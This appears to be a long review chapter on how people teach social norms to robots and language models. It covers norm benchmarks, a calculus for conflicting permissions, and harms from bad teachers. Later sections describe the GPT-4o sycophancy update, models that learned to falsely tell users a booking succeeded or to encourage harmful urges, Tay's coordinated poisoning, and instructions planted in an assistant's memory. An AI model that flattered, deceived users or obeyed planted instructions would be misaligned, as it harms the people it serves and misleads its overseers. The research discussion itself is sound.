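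When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. The table shows percentage compliance for some of the tasks, with the three models combined.

| Task | Goal alone | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting belongings | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Giving way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Approaching before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
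| Avoiding private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Giving priority to an elder | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
| Washing used dishes | 0 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Road crossing | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| All eleven tasks | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |

A general reminder was nearly enough when somebody stood in the agent's way or a drink belonged to a friend. In those cases, a teacher could say little more than "mind your manners" and leave the rest to the model. For the bedrooms, she would have to state the rule. The reminder achieved nothing for the dishes, though the zero may be too harsh. The agent's goal was to eat some bread, and the test ended once the model classified that goal as met, so the agent had no chance to wash up later in the evening, which people can do without breaking a norm.

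How easily people could state a norm poorly predicted how much stating it helped. "Use the crosswalk" is a plain instruction, but it raised compliance only from 56 to 58 of 150 trials, presumably because the agents had difficulty planning the route. Stating the norm of walking over to somebody before talking helped a lot, even though that norm seems to be a matter of degree. But the agents chose ready-made actions, so the test cannot show whether they would have stopped at a comfortable distance.

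### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the relevant facts without the rule, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached when given the rule. Five general norms retrieved from a bank of more than 150,000 raised it only to 24.5%. They conclude that the model mainly had trouble identifying which facts mattered, and that additional general knowledge of norms would not help much.

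The comparison overstates this somewhat, because some of the descriptions almost state the norm. The one for bedrooms, for example, includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open. Also, nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant to the scene. Still, the model did well with many descriptions that only stated facts, such as that several people were standing in an ordered line.

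Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to write hints for Gemini from an image of the scene. The small model identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2%. Joint success, which means reaching the goal without breaking the norm, rose from 19.5% to 46.0%. When the small model wrote its hints without the image, joint success was only 15.8%, so much of the hints' benefit came from the scene itself.

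Putting a whole scene into words is slow. For *NORA*, a test that Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built from first-person videos, annotators looked at a decision moment of about five seconds and wrote down the visible facts, the reasons for acting based on those facts, and the actions those reasons supported. Each clip took 30 to 45 minutes. People annotated 190 clips, listing on average about seven facts, five reasons and three reasonable actions for each, though Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are incomplete. A language model annotated another 1,230 clips. A resident could tell a robot any one of these facts, reasons or actions, but she could not list them all in advance for every five seconds of its day.

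Twelve models then had to propose actions and justify them. The main score, $R$, combines how well a model's actions, facts and supporting reasons match the annotators':

$$R = (Q_A \cdot Q_F \cdot Q_S)^{1/3}$$

Because the three scores are multiplied, a good action with the wrong reasons gets a lower score. GPT-5.2 did best, with an $R$ of 0.385. Most models did better at recovering the facts than at finding the range of reasonable actions.

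In one clip, the person wearing the camera holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player while others wait across the net. Qwen3-VL-8B predicted that she would serve it over the net and gave reasons about keeping the rally going. It had recognised the game and filled in what players usually do.

The models' low scores do not mean that they are worse than people, who also scored low. Three participants who each gave an action, a fact and a reason for 30 clips scored 0.257 on how closely their actions matched the annotations. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 when asked simply what to do next, but the conditions differed, and Li, Ma and colleagues do not claim that the models did better. Two annotators working on the same clip agreed much more on the reasons (0.91) than on the best action (0.61). When people write down the same reasons and still choose different actions, no sentence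 could have told the robot the one right thing to do.

### What is still worth saying

A language model's background knowledge fills many of the gaps that would stop a symbolic learner. It includes the everyday meaning of most words, many of the usual excuses and most of the norms that people assume. It is less reliable when it is unclear whether a word applies to a case. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes tests in which models judged whether a term in a legal text covered a disputed case. Their answers partly agreed with people's, but even leading models sometimes gave an implausible yes or no.

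When a model fills a gap wrongly, it often seems to replace the particular thing with the usual one, as with the shuttlecock. These errors are hard to catch because a language model can produce something plausible for almost any slot, whereas a symbolic learner's record shows an empty slot where nobody gave a context. A lay teacher can't easily tell which parts of the model's output came from her and which were guesses.

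She doesn't always have to state a norm to prevent such guesses. If the robot already has the norm that one doesn't wake people without a reason, telling it "Maria sleeps until nine" may be enough.

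## Whether a stated norm governs what the machine does

A norm may not control what the machine does, even if the teacher words it well and the machine records it correctly. If Maria tells the robot on Monday that she sleeps until nine and on Wednesday that it can wake her for visitors, the robot has to work out how much of Monday's rule still applies. It may also have learned in training that care-home residents get up at seven, and act on that instead.

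### Keeping up with a teacher's exceptions

Karli tells her assistant, "Do not share my medical records." After marrying, she says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." After having children, she adds, "You must share my health conditions with my children." *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses this example to introduce a defeasible calculus, a set of inference rules whose conclusions a later statement can overturn. As with the rules in Olson's dissertation, the conclusions depend on which of a teacher's statements is newer and which is more specific.

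The calculus compares what the statements cover. Telling somebody Karli's prescriptions falls under sharing her medical records, because it always involves sharing them. Two statements conflict only in situations to which both apply. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of someone who demands help with the cooking on Mondays and later forbids such help in the mornings. The demand and the ban conflict only on Monday mornings.

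A conflict is direct when both statements concern the same act, indirect when one act falls under the other, and intersecting when the acts overlap but neither contains the other. The table applies the 2026 rules to pairs of statements Karli might make.

| Conflict | Earlier statement | Later statement | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Do not share my medical records." | "You may share my medical records." | Share them |
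| Indirect | "Do not share my medical records." | "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." | Tell him that and nothing else |
| Indirect | "You must share my health conditions with my children." | "Do not share my medical records." | Share nothing |
| Indirect | "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." | "You may share my medical records." | Share them, except her prescriptions with her husband |
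| Intersecting | "Do not upset my husband." | "You may share my medical records." | Share them unless it upsets him |

To state the rule behind the table, suppose Karli permitted an act $b_P$ at time $t_P$ and banned an act $b_F$ at time $t_F$. The assistant is considering a particular act $b$ that the permission covers, in a situation where both statements apply. If $x \Rightarrow y$ means that doing $x$ always involves doing $y$, the ban defeats the permission when

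$$(t_F > t_P \ \text{and}\ b_P \Rightarrow b_F) \quad \text{or} \quad (b \Rightarrow b_F \ \text{and}\ b_P \not\Rightarrow b_F)$$

A ban cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission allows. A ban that covers only part of a permission removes that part, whichever was stated first.

The assistant also needs a default for acts that nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and allowing simple ones, such as walking or sitting. The default affects what a permission does. If sharing is forbidden by default, Karli's statement "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" allows one kind of disclosure to one person. If sharing is allowed by default, the statement changes nothing, because the assistant could already tell the husband. It could also tell the neighbours, although most people would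 take Karli to mean that the neighbours shouldn't know.

In the 2026 version, a permission extends to every more specific act. It did not in the 2024 version, which stayed closer to standard deontic logic, where permission to share records implies nothing about any particular way of sharing them. The change makes permissions useful, but it also means they are applied literally. "You may share my medical records" allows the assistant to share them with anyone who asks, unless Karli has banned it.

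The calculus treats "must" as "may". When Karli says that the assistant must share her health conditions with her children, the assistant gains permission to do so but no intention, so it won't tell them unless something else prompts it. Olson and colleagues describe norms in this system as guard rails rather than motivators, which means that a ban restricts what the assistant does but a duty does not make it act.

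### What a later permission cannot undo

The behavior in the fourth row of the table can preserve a ban that the user meant to lift. Suppose that, while planning a surprise or during a quarrel, Karli forbade the assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Months later she says, "You may share my medical records", meaning with everybody, including him. The ban stays in force. To lift it, she has to remember it and specifically permit the assistant to tell him about her prescriptions.

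Under the rules, a reminder can also cancel exceptions that the user meant to keep. If Karli repeats "Do not share my medical records" after making exceptions for her husband and children, the repeated ban is newer than the exceptions and cancels them, even if she only meant that the general rule still held.

For medical records, erring this way is sensible because Karli can correct an assistant that stays silent but cannot take back a disclosure. It works less well for everyday help. A resident recovering from a hip operation might tell the robot not to help with her shoes because she needs the practice. If she later says "You can help me get dressed", the robot would help with everything but the shoes, and she might not know why. The calculus identifies which earlier ban blocks the new permission, so a system using it could ask her, "Does that include your shoes?"

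This assumes the system has the facts it needs to compare acts. Without the fact that prescriptions belong to a medical record, it won't apply the ban on sharing records to them. Karli would then be protected only if the system forbids acts by default.

### Testing the calculus with SocialBot

Olson and colleagues built the calculus into SocialBot, the chatbot from Olson's dissertation. Users can tell it what they like, say who may know about it, and ask what other people like. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot first looks up what Karli has told it. If it finds nothing, it replies that it doesn't know. If it finds something, it checks whether Karli permits telling Jan, and otherwise replies that it can't say. The check is a precondition of the plan for answering, so the program cannot answer without passing it. (The refusal still gives something away, because Jan learns that there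 is something to tell.)

SocialBot gave the expected reply in all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues. Olson and colleagues wrote the expected replies themselves. Each dialogue contained two likes, two statements about sharing them and one question from another user. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He then says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the expected reply is "I can't say."

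That reply follows from the calculus. The ban applies to one person and the permission applies to one drink, so they intersect and the ban takes precedence. But Plato may well have meant the second sentence as an exception, and a friend who heard both might tell Socrates about the juice. The perfect score is good evidence that the program applies the calculus correctly. Testing whether the calculus matches what people mean would require asking people who say such things, and none took part.

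The test was also narrow, covering only the sharing of likes and dislikes, and only one person's norms at a time. The example of Karli's medical records appears only in the proofs. Each dialogue had two norms, so the test never included a sequence such as a ban, an exception and a repeated ban. SocialBot accepts only constrained English, so it probably couldn't interpret a sentence like "oh, and he can know about the juice thing."

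### Rules that go against custom

SocialBot's only expectation about who should know what is its default, whereas a language model has many expectations that could compete with a user's norm. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would follow a household's stated rule when it reversed the custom. In this simulation, a model controls a household robot during a week of family life. One of the six weeks follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with rules such as serving elders before children.

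Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes from that week, so that the robot had to serve the children first, for example, or hand something to an elder with one hand instead of both. They tested seven models on the reversed episodes. Of the 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed rule in 56. In the remaining case, Gemini 4 Argon kept searching its memory until it ran out of allowed calls.

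The result is strong, but it covers only cases in which the model had passed under the original rule. Kim and colleagues left out the other 20 of the 77 possible cases, half of them GPT-4o's. Over the full Seollal week of 100 episodes, the six newer models passed between 77% and 87%. The reversed rules were also easy to obey, because they stayed in the robot's prompt throughout, named the exact conduct and harmed nobody. Some may not have gone against the models' expectations. Eriksson and colleagues found that most models' default estimates of norms were closest to their estimates for the United States, where a rule such as serving children first would surprise few people.

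A norm is harder to obey when it restricts something other than the requested act. In another episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband Arthur asks the robot to get the blue guest towel ready if a friend is coming and to put it away if not. Either action would give him an answer about the visit. GPT-6 Astra suggested that he ask Margaret and left the towel where it was. GPT-4o moved the towel to the living room, while a Gemma model told Arthur that it knew of no visit and put the towel away.

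Across the three weeks that covered all the social skills, the best models from six developers passed about 87% of the episodes that required remembering something about a person, but 63% to 68% of those that depended on whom the robot was dealing with. The latter included keeping one resident's secret from another. A model can evidently remember that Margaret wants something kept from Arthur and still let him find out. As in Olson and colleagues' test, no lay teacher took part. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the storylines and dialogue, and human reviewers checked them.

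### When training has taken the other side

A household custom is fairly easy to overcome. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) looked at models that developers might have trained much harder towards one view. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to defend your view or defer when you disagree with a team leader. Each question had two answers that reflect opposite cultural values. They fine-tuned models to prefer the answers on one side, then instructed the models to answer from the other.

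Before this training, Llama-3.1 could take either side when told to on 88% of the questions not used in the training. Afterwards it could do so on 0.9%. It still followed instructions that agreed with its training, but when told to take the opposite view, it nearly always gave the trained answer.

The model mostly seems to have lost the ability to tell which answer the instruction called for. When Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked which of the two answers expressed it, the share of questions the model got right for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. After they trained the damaged model only on questions of this kind, it could again follow instructions for either side on 95% of questions, and by default it still gave the trained answer on 90%. The recognition questions resembled the instructions in wording, which may account for part of the recovery. So a developer can give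 a model a firm default and still have it follow users who want something else.

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the requested side, the score for its answers fell from 6.28 to 5.12 when the instructions went against its training. The model could still argue for a view even when it no longer picked the matching answer from a list.

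Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a similar effect, and the mathematics of the method explains why even a mild preference can become a fixed habit. The training rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If one answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, the ideal result of training is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

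where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 50$, an answer that started at even odds ends up about 148 times as likely as the alternative.

To imitate dissent among raters, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. Under the strongest pressure, the model still gave the majority's answer on 93% of new questions, about the same as when the raters were unanimous (92%). With a split of 55 to 45, it gave the majority's answer on 70%. This puts people whose norm differs from the majority's at a disadvantage, because the model adopts the majority's norm as its default and may also become worse at following theirs when they state it.

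Dierking and colleagues trained models on one value at a time to isolate the effect, and they do not claim that commercial models are this rigid. The high scores on LUDIUS suggest that current ones are not. The two tests also used different kinds of instruction. "Serve the children first" specifies the act, but a model told to put personal choice first must work out which answer that means, and the training had damaged that ability. If that explains the different results, a model is more likely to obey a resident when she states a specific rule than when she describes her values.

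### An earlier attempt to train in a minority's norms

A group whose norms differ from the majority's might prefer a model trained on its own norms. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, tried this with models that are now very old. They used a text generator to reverse the norms in Moral Stories, so that "Fat shaming is mean" became "It's good to fat shame". They then gave models a norm and an action, and tested whether the models could classify the action as moral or immoral by that norm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from ALBERT, the most accurate of the seven models.

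| ALBERT trained on | Tested on original norms | Tested on reversed norms |
|---|---|---|
| Original norms | 94.2 | 45.5 |
| Reversed norms | 27.8 | 93.0 |
| Original, reversed and neutral norms together | 90.8 | 88.1 |

The models learned the reversed norms almost as easily as the original ones, so their earlier exposure to majority norms was no great obstacle. But the model trained on reversed norms did far worse on the original norms than the 50% expected from guessing. Although it was shown the correct norm, it often gave the opposite verdict, presumably because it had learned verdicts about kinds of action instead of learning to apply the norm it was shown.

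Training on contradictory norms mostly fixed this. When the same action could be right under one norm and wrong under another, the model had to use the norm to do well. Kiehne and colleagues also split the task into two steps. The first classified the norm as requiring, allowing or forbidding something, and the second checked whether the action was a case of it, as eating a steak is a case of eating meat. With no fine-tuning of the second step, this method scored 78.2% on the original norms and 76.7% on the reversed ones. It was less accurate than ALBERT, but its accuracy barely changed when the norms were reversed, because the stated norm determined the verdict by design, as in SocialBot.

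None of these norms came from an actual minority. Real minorities agree with the majority on most matters, and their norms fit together in ways that reversed sentences do not. The models only judged actions, so the experiment cannot show how the models themselves would have behaved.

### Prompts, memories and parameters

Where a system keeps a norm affects how the norm fails. In LUDIUS, the household rules stay in the prompt all week, so the robot always has them. A rule that a resident states in conversation can be lost. When the conversation takes up 70% of the text the model can handle, another model rewrites the earlier turns as notes, and the robot loses the rule if the notes omit it.

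A norm can also stay in the prompt and have no effect. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three households, where it passed 67.0% of episodes when given the full text of every earlier scene of the week and 77.4% when it could instead search a store of facts extracted from those scenes. Having the full text was evidently not enough for the model to find and use the relevant parts. In one household, however, results fell slightly with the store. The episodes also tested many skills besides following norms, and the version with the store included an instruction to check it before acting on requests about people's belongings, plans or past events. Each episode lasted only a few simulated minutes, so the comparison shows more about long histories than about rules that fade during one long conversation.

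Stored memory can lose a norm at two points. The model that extracts facts may drop the rule or a condition attached to it, and the search may later miss it. The LUDIUS robot gets ten facts per search. Five are those most similar to its query, and the other five are chosen by similarity plus a bonus of

$$0.2\,e^{-d/0.5}$$

for a fact that is $d$ days older than the newest one. A fact from the newest day gets 0.2 and one from the day before gets about 0.03. This helps when Maria has changed her mind, because her latest statement is more likely to turn up. It works against old rules that still hold. If Arthur asks about Margaret's prescriptions, a search for "prescriptions" might find Tuesday's permission to share medical records but miss Sunday's "Do not upset Arthur", which has few words in common with the question.

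Even when the search finds both statements, nothing in the store marks one as an exception to the other, so the model has to work that out each time. The calculus would settle it the same way every time. SocialBot checks all of a user's norms before it answers, but the drawback is that it keeps bans the user has forgotten. A robot that relies on a store of remembered facts can also apply a norm to the wrong person or for too long. If its store includes "the chair by the window is Frank's", it may go on guarding the chair after Frank has moved out, unless somebody tells it he has left.

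A norm in the model's parameters cannot drop out of a conversation, but it is also the most likely to be applied where it doesn't belong. Dierking and colleagues left out every question about work and family when they trained their models. Llama-3.1 still gave the trained side's answer on 99% of those questions, and it could be instructed to take either side on only about 1%. If a care home's robot used a model fine-tuned on examples of staff deferring to the head nurse, it might start telling residents to defer to their children. A resident who objected could tell it to stop, but her instruction would be only in the prompt and might not override what the model had learned.

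## What mistaken, pleased or hostile teachers can do to a system

If a visitor wrongly tells the care-home robot that nobody may have second helpings, the residents of that one home go without them until somebody deletes the rule. The same error would affect millions of people if a developer trained it into a shared model.

The remedy for bad teaching depends on whether the teacher is mistaken about a norm, rewards whatever pleases her, or wants to cause trouble. Fixed moral axioms would stop some of the most cruel lessons, but most bad teaching is about matters that no axiom covers.

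### Customs that change after the lesson

A lesson can be correct when it is taught and wrong a month later. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) gives the example of the handshake. Within a few weeks of the start of the COVID-19 crisis, most people in Europe accepted that they should stop shaking hands. A receptionist robot that staff had taught in 2019 to offer visitors its hand would have kept doing so, although its teachers had made no mistake.

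A robot that counts statements would be slow to change. In Olson and Forbus's first system, where a majority of one decides, it would take 21 people to undo what 20 had taught. A robot that watches people would have trouble telling the first people to abandon a norm from people who are breaking it. Coggins and Steinert point out that twenty years ago an office worker dressed like Steve Jobs would have seemed not to know the dress code. A robot that reacts too slowly makes a fading norm look widely accepted and may delay the change, while one that reacts too quickly drops a norm that everybody else still follows.

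One or two visitors can change the robot's conclusion about whether people are giving up a custom. Suppose that 5% of visitors decline a handshake while the custom holds, and 50% decline once people are giving it up. The robot starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that people are giving it up. If three of the next ten visitors decline, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 10%. If four decline, it rises to 68%, and if five decline, to 98%. The result also depends on the starting percentages, which the robot would have to guess.

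Coggins and Steinert suggest retraining robots continually on current material. A simpler defence is for the robot to store the date of each lesson and later ask the teacher to confirm that the lesson still applies. The teacher would have to answer more questions, so the robot should ask most often about norms that could do harm if they were out of date. Coggins and Steinert's paper is a philosophical argument, and they did not test any of their remedies.

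### Prejudices and false reports

Teachers also pass on assumptions they haven't noticed. In another of Coggins and Steinert's examples, a company asks western European service workers which norms a receptionist robot should follow. The workers mention that visitors should uncover their faces indoors, and the robot starts asking Muslim women to remove religious dress. (Coggins and Steinert name the hijab, but it leaves the face visible. The problem would arise with a niqab.) Asking more western European workers would not help, just as asking more American crowdworkers would not have helped with Delphi. The company would have to ask the people the rule would apply to, which takes longer and requires it to know whom it has left out.

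People sometimes misreport even their own group's views. This can happen through pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately dislike a norm but keep quiet and comply because they think the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite research by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who found that many students disliked heavy drinking on campus and wrongly believed they were unusual. They also cite Hubert O'Gorman's finding from the 1970s that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation.

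A robot that learned from such a group would make matters worse, because its behaviour would look like further evidence that everyone supports the norm. Suppose the care-home residents dress up for dinner only because each thinks the others expect it. If the robot reminds Maria to change out of her slippers, she will be even more convinced that she is the only one who dislikes dressing up.

Coggins and Steinert recommend that researchers ask people in focus groups whether they truly endorse a norm. But people who hide their views from their neighbours may also hide them when those neighbours are in the group. The robot could instead ask each resident privately whether she would mind if others came in slippers, and whether she thinks the others would mind. A large gap between the two sets of answers would reveal the misunderstanding. This doubles the number of questions, and in a small home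 the results might reveal who said what.

### The GPT-4o update

People can know what they like and still teach a system badly. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them instead of what was true or right. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

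According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

New ratings can have this effect even if nobody alters the old signal. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.3 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, training favours the flattering answer when

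$$0.3\,w > 0.2\,(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.4$$

(These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same evidence OpenAI had just added to the training.

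OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. This defence takes time, and it requires a company to act on a few testers' unease despite evidence that its customers are happy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation.

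### What models learn from being liked

Meta measured the effect of such training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They used the predictions as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without the heart reward. A version trained with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more.

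The predictor was accurate across ten earlier models, where its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the share of messages that got hearts. But people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when the researchers optimised too strongly for this reward, the model kept writing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People also seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the predictor penalised some appropriate refusals. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, though helpfulness fell only slightly in the more moderate one. Keeping separate rewards limited these losses but did not prevent them.

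The worst effects may fall on a small number of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, which then failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges.

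When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The reason is clear from the quantity that the training maximises. If a share $p$ of users is susceptible, the average reward is

$$\bar{R} = (1-p)\,R_{\text{others}} + p\,R_{\text{susceptible}}$$

A model that can tell susceptible users from other users can earn more reward from the first group without earning less from the second. The most rewarding behaviour towards susceptible users is therefore the same whether they make up 2% of users or half. If they make up a smaller share, the model only has fewer chances to learn that behaviour.

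Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in this model. Williams and colleagues did not intend the simulations to represent typical users, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. Their argument requires only that some real users reward harmful answers and that a model can recognise those users.

They also tested two defences. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when these made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to detect.

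### How much people reward agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found it mostly an exaggeration to say that people generally teach models to flatter them. They examined three collections of human preferences between a model's answers, and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

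There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like better. In Community Alignment, which was designed to collect diverse values from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points. So a system can learn opposite lessons from the same kind of claim, depending on whom researchers ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers check their data for such cases and give them less weight, but they did not train a model to test this.

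They did test what happens when a language model judges answers by written criteria. They had a model write criteria for 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. The effect was modest, and criteria for randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. But someone who tells a system to "be supportive" probably doesn't want it to stop correcting people, and would not see the criteria a judge derived from those words.

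### When people say thank you for a failure

People also thank an assistant out of politeness. Kongsilp (*Learning through Discernment*, 2026) studied how this affects a small language model that trains every night on the day's work. The model carried out 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and a judge decided which attempts it should learn from. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse.

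Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version mistook polite remarks for approval when users had given up. In three of five runs on an online shopping test, the model being trained collapsed after learning from such mistakes on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and drew no lesson if they hadn't. With this check, four of five runs performed nearly as well for two weeks as a model trained on the true outcomes. Then they slowly declined, and by day 60 the model was doing no better than one that judged itself. The lessons were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them.

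Clear feedback doesn't help a system if the user doesn't know what happened. In one customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. The care-home robot would have the same problem if a resident thanked it for passing on a message that it had given to the wrong nurse. The robot could learn safely from her thanks only if it first told her what it had done or checked with the nurse.

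### Keeping a lesson with the person who gave it

A developer could limit the damage from all these teachers by applying each lesson only to the person who gave it. This protects everybody else, but it can make the teacher's own assistant worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed directly by a message from that user inviting agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Personalisation, which OpenAI offered as part of its remedy for sycophancy, may therefore increase it. OpenAI noted that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

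Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately more often with users who showed little openness to disagreement (34.2%) than with those who showed a lot (14.0%). An assistant that has learned its users' views may therefore be least likely to correct those who most need it.

Keeping every lesson private also deprives other users of good ones. If Maria points out that the model has misinterpreted a medicine label, everybody should benefit. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a way to sort such cases. A language model classifies each piece of feedback as relevant to users in general or not, and people then check for objective errors classified as personal and personal tastes classified as universal truths. Many social norms fit neither category. For example, the rule about taking turns with the television applies to more than one person,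 but only in one building. A system that learns norms would also need to store lessons for a particular household or workplace.

### Teachers who act together

Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abusive opinions on Twitter in March 2016. It repeated users' messages at first and later produced its own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Averaging over many teachers does little against such an effort, because its participants all deliberately teach the same error.

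One defence is to judge a lesson partly by the teacher's record. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* by training a small classifier to recognise offensive messages. Half of the simulated teachers labelled messages honestly and half were trolls of various kinds. One filter removed labels that disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data. Another also removed everything from teachers whose labels disagreed too often. The table shows the classifier's error rate in percent.

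| Who the other half of the teachers were | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by message and teacher | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teachers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Trolls who reversed most labels | 31 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| Careless teachers who labelled mostly at random | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Trolls who called everything safe | 21 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Trolls who sent only subtle abuse and called it safe | 21 | 31 | 28 | 5 |

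Looking at the teacher's record helped a great deal against most trolls but made no difference with careless teachers, whose errors follow no pattern. Both filters did more harm than good against subtle abuse. Such messages are hard to recognise even one at a time, and the stronger filter found only 63% of the bad examples, compared with 83% when trolls reversed labels. The experiment was small, with 200 training messages, about ten per teacher. Looking at a user's whole record again identified trolls better on real messages the public sent to a Meta chatbot.

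The filter also discards honest lessons. When trolls reversed labels, 46% of the examples it removed were fine. The lost lessons could come disproportionately from minorities, because the filter treats frequent disagreement as a sign of bad faith. For example, if an employee kept telling the receptionist robot that visitors may cover their faces while all her colleagues told it the opposite, the filter would treat her as a troll.

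Large numbers of honest users may not protect a shared model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in laboratory tests on small models that one ordinary user's ratings could change what a model told everyone. A developer who trains on ratings therefore has reason to review them first, although Williams and colleagues found that such reviews can miss subtle harm.

### Instructions planted in memory

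A hostile teacher can also target one person's assistant. An assistant that saves what people tell it, or what it reads on their behalf, may save an instruction its owner never gave. The harm stays with one user or household, but it may appear weeks later, when nobody remembers where the instruction came from. Williams and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour could become tied to one user's profile through a memory function. A developer who tests the model without that profile would not see that behaviour.

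Hillel and colleagues studied ratings, so their result does not show how often planted memories would succeed. The obvious defences are to record the source of every saved instruction, to have the assistant treat what it reads as information rather than orders, and to ask the owner before saving anything that will affect later behaviour. The owner should also be able to read and delete saved instructions. But an owner who is asked more often is more likely to approve requests without reading them.

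In a shared home, somebody also has to decide who may confirm a lesson. The robot could obey a visitor who tells it to stop, but save nothing he says until a nurse has approved it. If he is warning that Maria is now allergic to nuts, that delay could be dangerous. A developer might therefore let the robot save restrictions at once and require approval only for permissions, since doing less usually seems safer. However, a restriction such as "Don't bring Frank any water" could also cause harm.

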